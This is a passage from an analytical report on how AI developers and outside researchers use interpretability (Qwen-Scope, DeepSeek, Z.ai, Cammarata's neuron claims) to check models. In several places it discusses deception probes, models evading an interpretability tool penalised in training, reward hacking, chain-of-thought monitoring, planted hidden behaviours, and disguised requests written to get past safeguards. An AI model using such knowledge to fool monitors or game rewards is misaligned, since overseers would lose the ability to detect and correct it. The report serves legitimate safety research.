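Meta is closer than xAI to pairing preference training with interpretability, because outsiders can check FAIR's work but not Musk's debugger. They can read FAIR's method, run its code and see that its classifier raises too many false alarms to be useful as a monitor. Meta also has people who know how to build these tools, so it could begin studying Muse without hiring a team first.

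xAI may be ahead of Meta in the more important work, which is examining production models and tracing faults to their source. xAI says this is its aim, and it may have engineers doing it privately, while the newest model in Meta's published work is from 2024. But Musk has an obvious interest in saying that xAI is working on the problem, and he has given no example of a fault that the company found this way. One such example in a Grok model card would be stronger evidence than the interview and the advertisement together.

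The two companies' interpretability work makes no known difference to whether someone should trust Muse or Grok today. Meta's behavioural tests are relevant to that decision, and they are far more extensive than anything xAI describes in its framework. Meta has said publicly that these tests may miss reasoning that Muse Spark doesn't write down, and FAIR's researchers are among the people best placed to help Meta look for it.

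## Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers

Chinese developers differ widely in how much they are known to invest in interpretability. Alibaba has released a large set of interpretability tools for its Qwen models and shown in experiments that the tools can improve training. Z.ai has a safety team that works mainly on protecting its products. The Future of Life Institute found no safety papers from DeepSeek up to the end of May 2026, and there is even less evidence about Moonshot, ByteDance, Tencent and Ant Group. Chinese universities and state-backed institutes also study models' internals, but their research is not evidence of what the companies do.

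### Qwen-Scope

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen-Scope in April 2026. It consists of 14 sets of sparse autoencoders, two for each of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, and anyone can download them. According to the team's technical report, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), each set has one sparse autoencoder for every layer of its model. The seven models have 272 layers in total, so the release contains 544 sparse autoencoders.

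The team trained the sparse autoencoders on activations from text in the models' original training data, using a sample of 500 million tokens, according to Alibaba Cloud. Each autoencoder learned to reconstruct the activations of one layer using only its K largest coefficients, with K set to 50 or 100. In Qwen3-8B, a layer produces 4,096 activations per token, and the autoencoder's dictionary has 16 times as many entries, about 65,000. Even with K at 100, more than 99.8% of the dictionary is inactive on any token. For the two mixture-of-experts models among the seven, which use only part of their network for each token, the team also trained dictionaries with 64 times as many entries as activations, to capture finer distinctions.

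Two problems often spoil this kind of training. Some dictionary entries "die", meaning they never become active, so the team added a small term to the loss to keep them in use. By the end of training, almost all the dictionaries had a negligible number of dead entries. A few activations, often at the first token of a text, are so large that they dominate the reconstruction error, so the team left these out.

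Six of the seven models are base models, which have had only their initial training. For the seventh, Qwen3.5-27B, the team used the instruction-tuned version. Using base models limits Qwen-Scope's usefulness for checking preference training, because a dictionary for a base model may lack features that preference training creates or changes. The dictionary for Qwen3.5-27B suits this purpose best, but the team's main experiments on safety data and training use Qwen3 models.

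### Steering and choosing tests

The team demonstrated four uses for the dictionaries, beginning with steering a model by changing single features. One Qwen3 model mixed Chinese words into its answer to an English question. The team ranked the features by how active they were during the answer and found a very active one for Chinese. When it suppressed this feature, the model answered entirely in English. The team also strengthened a feature for classical Chinese, and the model continued a modern story in a classical style. These are individual demonstrations, like the arithmetic repairs by Meta's researchers, so they don't show how often the method works.

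Another use is deciding which tests to run on a model. The team treats the features that a benchmark activates as a fingerprint of the abilities it tests. If $F(D)$ is the set of features active at the end of at least one question in benchmark $D$, the share of one benchmark's features that another also covers is

$$\text{overlap}(D_1, D_2) = \frac{|F(D_1) \cap F(D_2)|}{|F(D_1)|}.$$

About 63% of the features in GSM8K, a set of school math problems, also appear in MATH, a set of competition problems, while only 10% of MATH's features appear in GSM8K. The team concludes that a developer who already uses MATH could drop GSM8K and lose little information. That depends on whether the other 37% of GSM8K's features matter, which the overlap alone does not show.

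The team also used features to estimate how many questions in a benchmark are redundant. It compared these estimates with results from running 26 versions of a model on 17 benchmarks, and the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.85. The method could save a developer a lot of computing. It might also help safety testers find areas that none of their tests cover, but the 17 benchmarks measure ordinary abilities such as knowledge, mathematics and programming.

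### Toxic text and refusals

The third use concerns data. The team first built a detector for toxic text from a few dictionary features. For each feature $f$, it measured how much more often the feature became active on toxic examples than on clean ones:

$$\Delta_f = P(f \text{ active} \mid \text{toxic}) - P(f \text{ active} \mid \text{clean}).$$

A feature active on 85% of toxic texts and 5% of clean ones would score 0.80. The detector uses the features with the highest scores and flags a text if any of them is active. In English, its F1 score was above 0.90 on both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. F1 combines the share of toxic texts a detector catches with the share of flagged texts that are toxic, and a perfect score is 1. Features found with English examples also worked well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic.

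The detector kept about 99% of its performance when the team used 90% fewer examples to choose features. A person can also see which feature set off an alarm and at which word. But the team did not compare the detector with an ordinary probe trained on the same examples. That comparison would have been useful, given Google DeepMind's disappointing results with probes built on features.

The team also used the dictionary to decide what new safety data to write. It ran existing examples of harmful and harmless requests through Qwen3-8B and recorded which features they activated. Another language model read a description of each feature and judged whether it was relevant to safety. The team then targeted the relevant features that no example had activated. For each one, a language model wrote a plain request and some versions disguised to get past a model's safeguards. The team kept only the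 requests that activated the target feature. The finished set activated 99.74% of the targeted features.

The team then trained Qwen3-8B on different mixtures of safety data, in addition to general instructions, and tested it on new requests.

| Safety examples used in training | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75% |
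| 8,000 existing | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing and 4,000 new, written without targets | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 existing and 4,000 new, written for target features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 existing | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

Safety accuracy gives equal weight to the two kinds of mistake. For the mixture with target features, it is

$$100 - \frac{24.0 + 20.5}{2} = 77.75.$$

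The targeted examples raised accuracy by 6 points over the same number of existing examples, entirely because the model refused fewer harmless requests. Harmful requests succeeded slightly more often, 24% of the time instead of 22%. The method is still valuable because a developer could give up some of the improvement to make refusals stricter.

Alibaba Cloud advertises that the method makes training data about 15 times more efficient. The figure seems to come from comparing the 8,000 examples in the targeted mixture with the 120,000 existing examples that did slightly better. The estimate is fragile because accuracy did not rise steadily with the amount of existing data. It was 70.25% with 40,000 existing examples, lower than with 8,000.

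### Removing unwanted Chinese words

The most direct use of interpretability in training targets answers that switch into the wrong language. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the same fault. Ordinary fine-tuning gives a model good answers to imitate but doesn't explicitly penalise it for switching languages. The fault is also rare, so the model gets few chances to learn to avoid it.

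The Qwen team first looked for the features responsible. For a language $L$, such as Chinese, each feature $s$ gets the score

$$v_s^L = \mu_s^L - \gamma_s^L,$$

where $\mu_s^L$ is its average activation on text in that language and $\gamma_s^L$ is its average on text in all the others. The features with the highest scores respond mainly to Chinese.

The team then checked whether these features were involved in the fault. In answers that switched to Chinese, the Chinese feature grew stronger over several tokens before the first Chinese word and peaked at the switch. When the team subtracted the feature just before that point, the model switched less often, while subtracting a feature for an unrelated language made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the Chinese feature helps cause the switch.

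Subtracting a feature in every conversation would be inconvenient, and it would leave the model's weights unchanged. The team therefore added a penalty to the loss used in fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(f_s(x) - \alpha_j\big)\Big].$$

The sum covers the Chinese features, and $f_s(x)$ is the strength of feature $s$ before the sparse autoencoder discards the smaller coefficients. The constant $\alpha_j$ is the feature's usual strength in the training text's language, $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

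Suppose a Chinese feature usually has a strength of 0.5 in English text. If it reaches 2.0 at a token in an English answer, the penalty is 1.5, and with λ at 0.1 the loss rises by 0.15. If its strength is 0.3, there is no penalty. Training thus discourages the feature from becoming unusually strong in English answers. The penalty doesn't apply to text that is meant to be in Chinese, so it doesn't discourage the model from writing Chinese when a user wants it.

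The results below are the percentages of answers that contained the unwanted language, after fine-tuning on 210,000 examples.

| Model | Unwanted language | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Chinese | 0.81% | 0.22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Russian | 0.19% | 0.03% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Korean | 0.36% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 0.96% | 0.66% |
| Qwen3-8B | Russian | 0.16% | 0.07% |
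| Qwen3-8B | Korean | 0.43% | 0.07% |

The penalty would reduce the number of answers with unwanted Chinese from 81 to 22 per 10,000 for the smaller model, but only from 96 to 66 for the larger one. The weaker result matters because Alibaba's main products are larger still.

The team says its method consistently beat the alternatives, but the margins on the larger model were often small. Reinforcement learning reduced unwanted Chinese to 0.70%, nearly as low as the penalty. With a smaller training set of 110,000 examples, it did slightly better than the penalty on unwanted Russian, at 0.06% against 0.07%. The penalty may also have reduced some of the larger model's abilities, since its scores on seven general benchmarks changed by between −2.9 and +2.4 points.

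#### A penalty on activations

Anthropic traced the same fault to its training data without using its interpretability tool's readings in the reward. Alibaba added its tool's readings to the training loss, which risks teaching the model to evade the tool.

The danger is small with unwanted Chinese because anyone can check whether an English answer contains Chinese characters. The team measured success by counting the answers that did, without relying on the feature. The count would have stayed high if the model had learned to produce Chinese by some other internal route.

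A developer who penalised a deception feature would not have such a simple check, so the good results with Chinese, Russian and Korean words do not justify using this method against hidden motives.

### Endless repetition

The team dealt differently with another rare fault, in which a model repeats the same text without stopping. It found features that became much stronger as the repetition continued. Strengthening them made normal answers repetitive, and weakening them reduced repetition. But the same features were also active when a model had good reason to repeat something, such as the options in a multiple-choice question, so a penalty like the one for Chinese might have damaged that ability.

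Instead, the team used the features to create bad examples for reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches a model little about a fault that almost never appears. If one answer in 1,000 repeats endlessly and the model makes eight attempts at each task, the share of tasks with at least one such answer is only

$$1 - 0.999^8 \approx 0.8\%.$$

The team replaced one attempt in each group with an answer the model produced while the team strengthened its repetition features. This gave the model regular practice in avoiding repetition. On three Qwen3 models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, repetition fell faster and to a much lower level than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

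An earlier attempt to use steering to produce *better* answers had failed because steering could not supply the exact reasoning that a difficult problem needs, and it sometimes made the writing less fluent. Bad answers are easier to produce, and clumsy writing does no harm in an answer the model is learning to avoid.

This method is safer than penalising a feature directly, because the reward depends on the answer, and lowering the feature's measured activation does not itself increase the reward. In principle, a developer could use it to train against other rare faults. To train against deception, though, the developer would still need a reward that penalised deceptive answers.

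### Safety work or product improvement

Alibaba presents Qwen-Scope mainly as a way to build better models. Alibaba Cloud emphasises cheaper testing, less need for labelled data, and fewer answers that mix languages or repeat themselves. It suggests that interpretability could become "one of the core engines driving model evolution". The Qwen team's report also mentions the reliability and trustworthiness of language models, and says interpretability should help people audit and control them.

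Toxic text and harmful requests are safety problems, so part of the project is safety work. But none of its experiments tests for the problems that make interpretability most valuable as a check on preference training, such as deception, deliberate underperformance or unspoken awareness of a test. The same dictionaries could help with these problems too, whatever the project's purpose. Alibaba has already trained them, and its safety staff or anyone else could search them for features related to deception. Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* (2026) lets people browse features from Qwen3.5-2B on a public website.

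Alibaba easily passes the research test. It also passes the tools test, because Qwen-Scope's dictionaries are for models that Alibaba offers to users, whereas Meta's researchers built their tools for a small Llama model from 2024. However, the largest model Qwen-Scope covers has 35 billion weights, and Alibaba makes far larger ones, including a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion.

Whether Alibaba meets the training test is harder to judge. The Qwen team used what it found inside models to change both their training data and their training objectives, then measured the effects. No other developer has published such a broad demonstration. But these were experiments, and Alibaba has not shown that it trained any Qwen product this way. OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment fell short of the test for the same reason. Alibaba could settle the matter by identifying, in a Qwen model card, a fault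 that it found and corrected with these tools.

Alibaba has not shown that it uses Qwen-Scope in release decisions or monitoring, and it fails the policy test because it has no safety framework. The Future of Life Institute says Alibaba has one team working on safety for the Qwen models and another on security across the company. Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey, so it is unclear whether either team works with the people who built Qwen-Scope. The institute does credit Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour.

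### DeepSeek

DeepSeek writes at length about how it trains its models, for example in its report on DeepSeek-V4, but has said much less about safety. The Future of Life Institute found no safety papers from DeepSeek and no public strategy for existential risk. It criticised DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai for leaving existential risk entirely to government guidance, which it called "complete passivity".

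DeepSeek works on reducing reward hacking by AI agents, a problem that interpretability could help with. AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, covered this work in October 2026. A developer can reduce reward hacking by improving the tasks or the automatic checks, without examining the model's activations, so this safety work doesn't show that DeepSeek passes any of the five tests.

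None of this evidence shows DeepSeek using interpretability to check its models. Whether it passes the research test is less clear, because the institute looked only for papers on extreme risks. Developers also study what happens inside a network to make it faster or more capable, and a DeepSeek paper of that kind would pass the test but not appear in the institute's count.

### Z.ai

Z.ai is easier to assess because it answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. It reported one technical safety team, the Safety Center, with more than ten full-time technical staff. The team works on "immediate product safety", which includes preventing people from bypassing the model's safeguards, building classifiers for unsafe content and controlling safety during use.

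The survey distinguished this kind of work from longer-term research and gave mechanistic interpretability as an example of the latter. Z.ai listed no team for longer-term research. Some staff may do interpretability work elsewhere in the company, but the answer is fairly good evidence that such work is not a large part of Z.ai's safety effort. Z.ai did not specify whether its classifiers use activations, as Google's misuse probes do, or only text, so it has not shown that it passes the tools test or the release and monitoring test.

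To monitor internal use, Z.ai keeps records of all inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. It told the institute that it can also automatically edit or replace suspicious outputs as they appear. These measures could stop some harm from a misaligned model, but only if a person or an automated system recognises the output as suspicious.

#### Legible reasoning

The institute also asked companies which principles they support for models' written reasoning. Z.ai agreed that models should reason in ways people can understand and that developers should avoid opaque methods. It also agreed that developers should be careful about training away undesired reasoning, because this may teach a model to be deceptive. OpenAI endorsed only the principle of caution about training away undesired reasoning. Neither company endorsed the principle that developers should disclose how their training puts pressure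 on a model's reasoning.

Z.ai's stated support for readable reasoning is stronger than OpenAI's. The principle concerns chain-of-thought monitoring, so it doesn't help Z.ai with any of the five tests. OpenAI has published evaluations of how well people can monitor its models' reasoning, and a comparable evaluation of Z.ai's GLM models would be more informative than the survey answer.

#### Testing for deception

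Another of Z.ai's answers suggests that its safety work extends beyond everyday product problems. The survey asked whether companies had deliberately trained their latest model to be good at dangerous tasks, to learn how harmful it could become. Z.ai said it had done this for deceptive alignment and autonomy. OpenAI had not done this with GPT-5.5, and considered such testing unnecessary for a model whose weights it doesn't release.

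A model that developers have trained to deceive is also useful for testing interpretability methods, because the developers know what the methods should find. For this reason, Anthropic tested natural language autoencoders on a model with a planted motive. Z.ai could use its own test model to check whether a probe detects deception, but it has not said that it uses the model this way.

Z.ai also told the institute that it has an internal strategy for keeping very advanced AI under control. It has not published the strategy because the field is developing quickly and many solutions remain uncertain. That is an understandable reason not to promise a particular method, but outsiders cannot tell whether the strategy includes interpretability.

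### Moonshot, ByteDance, Tencent and Ant Group

The Future of Life Institute did not grade these four companies, so its survey and its count of safety papers don't cover them. Their known safety work includes several projects that don't depend on interpretability. That known work is weak evidence about what else they do, especially at companies as large as ByteDance and Tencent.

Moonshot's known safety measures concern misuse. In October 2026, AI Safety in China reported that Moonshot had restricted the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks. A company can impose such limits with refusal training or text classifiers, though probes could also help.

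ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has a new AI data and safety department with the same rank as Seed, ByteDance's AI research division, according to TechNode's *bytedance reportedly forms new ai data and safety department* (2026). Wang Yinglei, who previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok, leads it. The department grew out of a data team from 2023, and it reportedly collects, generates, cleans and grades data for ByteDance's models. Its reported duties don't include producing interpretability findings. Better data can make a model safer, though, and a team that controls the data would be well placed to act on such findings, as Anthropic did with its mistranslated examples.

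ByteDance and Tencent have also co-written safety papers with other institutions. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) lists one by Shanghai AI Lab, ByteDance and others on testing how safely models answer scientific questions, and another by Tsinghua University, Tencent and others on safety risks that arise during training. Neither title suggests that the paper studies models' internals.

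Ant Group, the financial technology company affiliated with Alibaba, has worked on the security of AI agents with Tsinghua University, according to AI Safety in China (2026). It has also tested DeepSeek R1 with CAICT, a state research institute, according to a CAICT report partly translated in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). They checked both the model's written reasoning and its final answers for sensitive content. Checking the reasoning could catch material that the answer leaves out, but it is a form of chain-of-thought monitoring.

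### Universities and state-backed institutes

China produces much more safety research than these companies' records suggest. AI Safety in China reports that Concordia AI's database has more than 700 technical safety papers by Chinese authors from April 2023 to November 2025. The Future of Life Institute counted only four from the three Chinese companies in its index. The two counts use different rules, but that can't explain most of the gap, so most of the research must come from outside these companies.

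Chinese research on frontier AI safety has also grown quickly. Concordia's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 papers a month and found that research on interpreting frontier models was more limited than work in other areas. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), a podcast episode that draws on Concordia's database, puts the rate at 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026 and says that interpretability is growing too. Concordia published a new edition of its survey in July 2026.

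The podcast's host spent two weeks in China and found that universities do much of the work that non-profits do in the United States. Independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research have no real Chinese equivalent. Chinese safety researchers usually have academic careers, and their reasons for publishing differ from those of a company preparing a product.

Shanghai AI Lab develops AI models, as companies do, but IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* describes it as a government-backed research institution that mainly aims to support China's AI industry. Safety is not its stated focus, but it has built widely used tools for testing models. According to AI Safety in China, its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs a new working group on AI safety standards, so the institute may influence what companies have to do.

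In March 2026 Shanghai AI Lab published *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*, which, according to The Cognitive Revolution, starts from the gap between a model's surface compliance and its unaligned internal representations. The same month, researchers from Peking University and elsewhere published a paper on finding and reactivating hidden safety mechanisms in post-trained models.

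Some of the institute's diagnostic work doesn't involve interpretability. Its AgentDoG system monitors AI agents and explains where a risk came from and how the agent failed. AI Safety in China describes it as a set of language models that judge records of what agents do. The system bases its explanations on an agent's behaviour and doesn't need access to the agent's activations.

Some Chinese work on model internals is also hard to find. The podcast's host saw a presentation in Shanghai about isolating dangerous abilities in parts of a mixture-of-experts model, so that a developer could switch those parts off. Searches in English and Chinese turned up no published paper. If the presenters work for a company, it may be doing relevant research that no count of papers would include.

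If Shanghai AI Lab found a fault in a model's activations and ByteDance changed its training as a result, the change would count towards the training test, as with Goodfire's work at OpenAI. The two have already collaborated on a paper on scientific questions, but it tests what models write rather than their activations.

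## Whether outside study of open-weight models fills the gap

Interpretability research requires a model's weights, and several developers that do little of it publish theirs. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba, for example, let anyone download the weights of many of their models, so outsiders can study them. A developer's own work still matters, because outsiders usually begin only after a release, and nobody at the developer has to act on what they find.

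### Which models outsiders can study

Researchers who have a model's weights can run it themselves and record every activation, as probes, steering and sparse autoencoders require. Without the weights, they depend on private access, such as Goodfire's access at OpenAI.

The argument does not apply to Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's main GPT models, whose weights are secret. It applies to only some of Alibaba's models, because the company withheld the weights of a few of its largest, such as Qwen3-Max. Meta published the weights of Llama but not of Muse Spark, so outsiders can study only Muse's output until Meta releases the weights of a later Muse model, as it plans to do. xAI released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 and Grok 2.5 in August 2025, but by August 2025 it had already moved its users to Grok 4, whose weights it did not release.

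Outsiders have built many tools for the open models. Neuronpedia (2026) lists sparse autoencoders by independent researchers for several Qwen models, and one by Goodfire for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A team at Fudan University made a set for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. That model is a small Llama that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1, so these autoencoders don't show what happens inside R1.

### Cammarata's claim about neurons

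Nick Cammarata, the Goodfire researcher whose work interested Sam Altman, thinks outsiders may not need such tools. He argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had been wrong to give up on reading single neurons.

A neuron here is one unit in a model's MLP blocks. In Qwen models, neuron $n$ takes in the activations $x$ and computes a single number:

$$a_n = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_n \cdot x)\,(u_n \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z).$$

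The neuron then adds $a_n w_n$ to the activations that later layers use. Training fixes the vectors $g_n$, $u_n$ and $w_n$. Since $a_n$ can be positive or negative, and a neuron may function differently in each case, Cammarata counts the two signs as separate "poles".

In preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.

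This contradicts the usual view that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. A famous piece of evidence for that view was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who had helped establish this reading, looked again and decided that the neuron detects a V shape. It also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable. After Cammarata retrained the model with a more modern architecture, on the same data and at the same size, he found 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret.

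He attributes most of the remaining confusion to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts responding to related patterns as it learns. One neuron began by detecting "iy", came to detect "diy" and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

#### Testing the neurons of a Qwen model

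Cammarata left the details on Kimi K3 to a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, but that paper's main results are for a much smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could treat the smaller model's neurons as separate, describable parts.

The researchers first tested how many neurons matter for each token by setting the weakest 92.2% of that token's activations in the model's expert blocks to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They could therefore concentrate on strong activations, which are easier to interpret.

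They then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later neurons used its output. They grouped the results into "modes", each a distinct role. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect.

Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. A judge model that read only the description could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This is fairly easy, since most random passages have little to do with, for example, a neuron that responds to Colorado. A harder test was to switch the neuron off and replace its values with ones that a model guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens,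 which is good evidence that the descriptions captured what the neurons respond to.

Other work supports the same conclusion. Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons were as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as the features of sparse autoencoders (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026). Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, 2026). In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one neuron responds to prompts about a password cracker and about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it contributes the word "John", because the password cracker is called John the Ripper. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

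#### How much the 90% figure means

Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying heavily on a single score. The percentage depends on how many weak activations the researcher includes and on what counts as "one thing". For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats, which one researcher might count as a second thing while another would not.

In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that this figure is not comparable with 90%, because the project studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model, with weaker tools and a different standard. A recheck of GPT-2 XL gives a fairer comparison. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, using modern AI tools, now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The sampling error is about four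 percentage points either way, so the uncertainty is mainly about what standard to use for calling a neuron interpretable.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks that standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he found the work interesting, but it did not significantly change his views, and several of Cammarata's examples still looked to him like mixtures of unrelated things. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because researchers could know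 what each part of a model represents without understanding how the parts work together.

Nanda also worries about combinations of neurons. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Qwen3-8B has 442,368 neurons and therefore about 98 billion pairs, too many for anyone to inspect one by one. Cammarata replies that each part researchers understand makes the others easier to understand, just as each solved clue in a crossword restricts the others.

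inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, provides some evidence on how hard the crossword is. This group repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, always allowing the loss to rise by 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number. In Qwen3, the number rose from about 31,000 in the model with 0.6 billion weights to 187,000 in the one with 14 billion. In Gemma 3 it rose from 14,000 to 286,000. The group also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% for Qwen3.6 left out a block of neurons that is always on. With that block included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. None of this tests whether 90% of poles have one job, which the group plans to study next. But even if every neuron had a clear label, an auditor would still have to explain how tens of thousands of them interact to produce one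 token.

If Cammarata's unexplained share of 2% to 4% also held for Qwen3-8B, 18,000 to 35,000 poles would have no explanation, and a rare fault might depend on some of them.

### Outside studies of safety questions

Some outsiders have used open models to study safety. Boxo and colleagues trained their deception probes on Llama and Qwen models, including versions that DeepSeek had fine-tuned. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested single neurons on similar tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had planted by fine-tuning. The auditor could compare each neuron in the fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which outsiders can do whenever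 a developer publishes both versions.

Their most worrying result is about unlearning, which developers might use to remove dangerous knowledge before they publish a model's weights. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget material useful for cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Tests of a model's answers can miss this fault, and it is worse in an open model because anyone with the weights can try to recover the knowledge.

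Another experiment, on Qwen3-8B, concerned the identity that a model learns in post-training. When asked "Who are you?", it normally answers that it is Qwen, a language model from Alibaba Cloud. For the *Neuron Persona Library*, researchers pushed the model's activations along each neuron's output vector in turn, in both directions, and asked again:

$$h' = h \pm \alpha\, r\, \frac{w_n}{\|w_n\|}.$$

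Here $r$ is the typical length of the activation vector $h$ at that layer. The value of α starts at 1.25 and falls if the reply is incoherent. The model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI in 34,220 of 884,736 replies (3.9%), including "I am a smallpox virus" after one push.

The experiment shows that many other identities remain available inside the network after post-training. It doesn't show that they are likely to appear in ordinary use, because the researchers applied a very large push, longer than the typical activation vector. The results are also rough, since another AI model sorted the replies and no person checked its labels. When the researchers repeated 580 of the clearest cases under slightly different computing conditions, 536 gave the same result.

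Outsiders have therefore learned things about Qwen and Llama, some relevant to safety, but they are not always independent of the big developers. Shone and Dunlap both list Anthropic as their affiliation, and Shone did the work in its fellowship programme, so this research on open models exists partly because a company with closed models supported it.

### Timing

Outside researchers normally get the weights on release day, so their work can't inform the decision to release. They often publish much later. Alibaba released Qwen3-32B in April 2025, about a year and a half before Cammarata's essay. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in the same month that Cammarata reported on Kimi K3.

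If a problem is found after release, the developer of a closed model can correct or withdraw the model, but the developer of an open model can only publish a better version, because it can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded. Businesses that run the model on their own servers can still respond to a late finding by adding a probe or switching to another model, but the finding won't stop someone who wants the dangerous behaviour. A company that discovered before release that its unlearning had failed could withhold the weights, while an outsider who discovers it afterwards can only warn people, including those who want to recover the knowledge.

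### Training data and checkpoints

Weights also leave out much of what a researcher needs to find the cause of a fault. Anthropic could explain why Claude Opus 4.6 switched languages because its staff could search the training data for half-translated examples. An outsider who saw the same fault in Qwen could identify the features involved, but would have to guess which examples caused it.

Checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, would help show when a fault appeared. They also matter for Cammarata's theory about how neurons grow. He could retrain InceptionV1 and watch this happen, but nobody outside a large company can do that with Kimi K3.

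DeepSeek is a partial exception. When it released its first general language models in 2023, with 7 billion and 67 billion weights, it also published intermediate checkpoints from their initial training, but not the training data. Researchers can use these checkpoints to study how abilities emerge in a language model. Because the checkpoints predate any preference training, they would not help anyone find out whether such training had taught DeepSeek-V4 to mislead people.

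### Computing power

Many outsiders also lack the computers to study the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3*. At one byte per weight, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill 35 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, whereas Qwen3-32B would fit on one.

Recording activations takes still more space. Suppose researchers wanted to save the activations from all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B for 500 million tokens, the amount of text that Alibaba used for Qwen-Scope. With 4,096 activations per layer and two bytes for each, they would need

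$$5 \times 10^8 \times 4{,}096 \times 36 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 147 \text{ terabytes},$$

and that is for a small model. They can save less by processing the activations as they go, but then have to run the model again for each new experiment. In Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale*, the company describes the special engineering it needed just to apply standard techniques to Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion weights.

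Most outside work is therefore on much smaller models. The largest model inneratom-ai tested has 35 billion weights, and the persona experiment used one with 8 billion. If Cammarata is right, researchers could avoid training a new sparse autoencoder for every model, which would make large models easier to study, though they would still have to run the models.

### From a finding to a decision

Even a timely and correct finding may change nothing, because publishing a model's weights doesn't commit a company to act on what outsiders find. No known change to a Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek or Llama model resulted from the studies above. Developers can read these studies, and Alibaba is better placed than most to use them in its next model because it has its own interpretability researchers. DeepSeek and Moonshot have not described any process for using such research.

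Goodfire studied Moonshot's Kimi by downloading the weights after release, so its work could at best affect a later model, and Moonshot has no obligation to respond. Researchers with the same skills inside OpenAI could affect a model before its release.

Moonshot or DeepSeek could remove most of these obstacles by giving outside researchers the weights and some training data before release, and by promising to respond to their findings. But a company that did this would itself be investing in interpretability, so having outside researchers available is no reason for it to invest less.

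## Why developers differ and whether the difference matters

No frontier developer has published a full explanation of why it does or doesn't invest in interpretability. A few reasons are documented, mainly in founders' statements, and the rest are guesses that fit the pattern more or less well. Output tests clearly miss some faults, but it is less clear that today's interpretability tools catch enough of them for the differences in investment to matter much for safety.

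### Founders and early hiring

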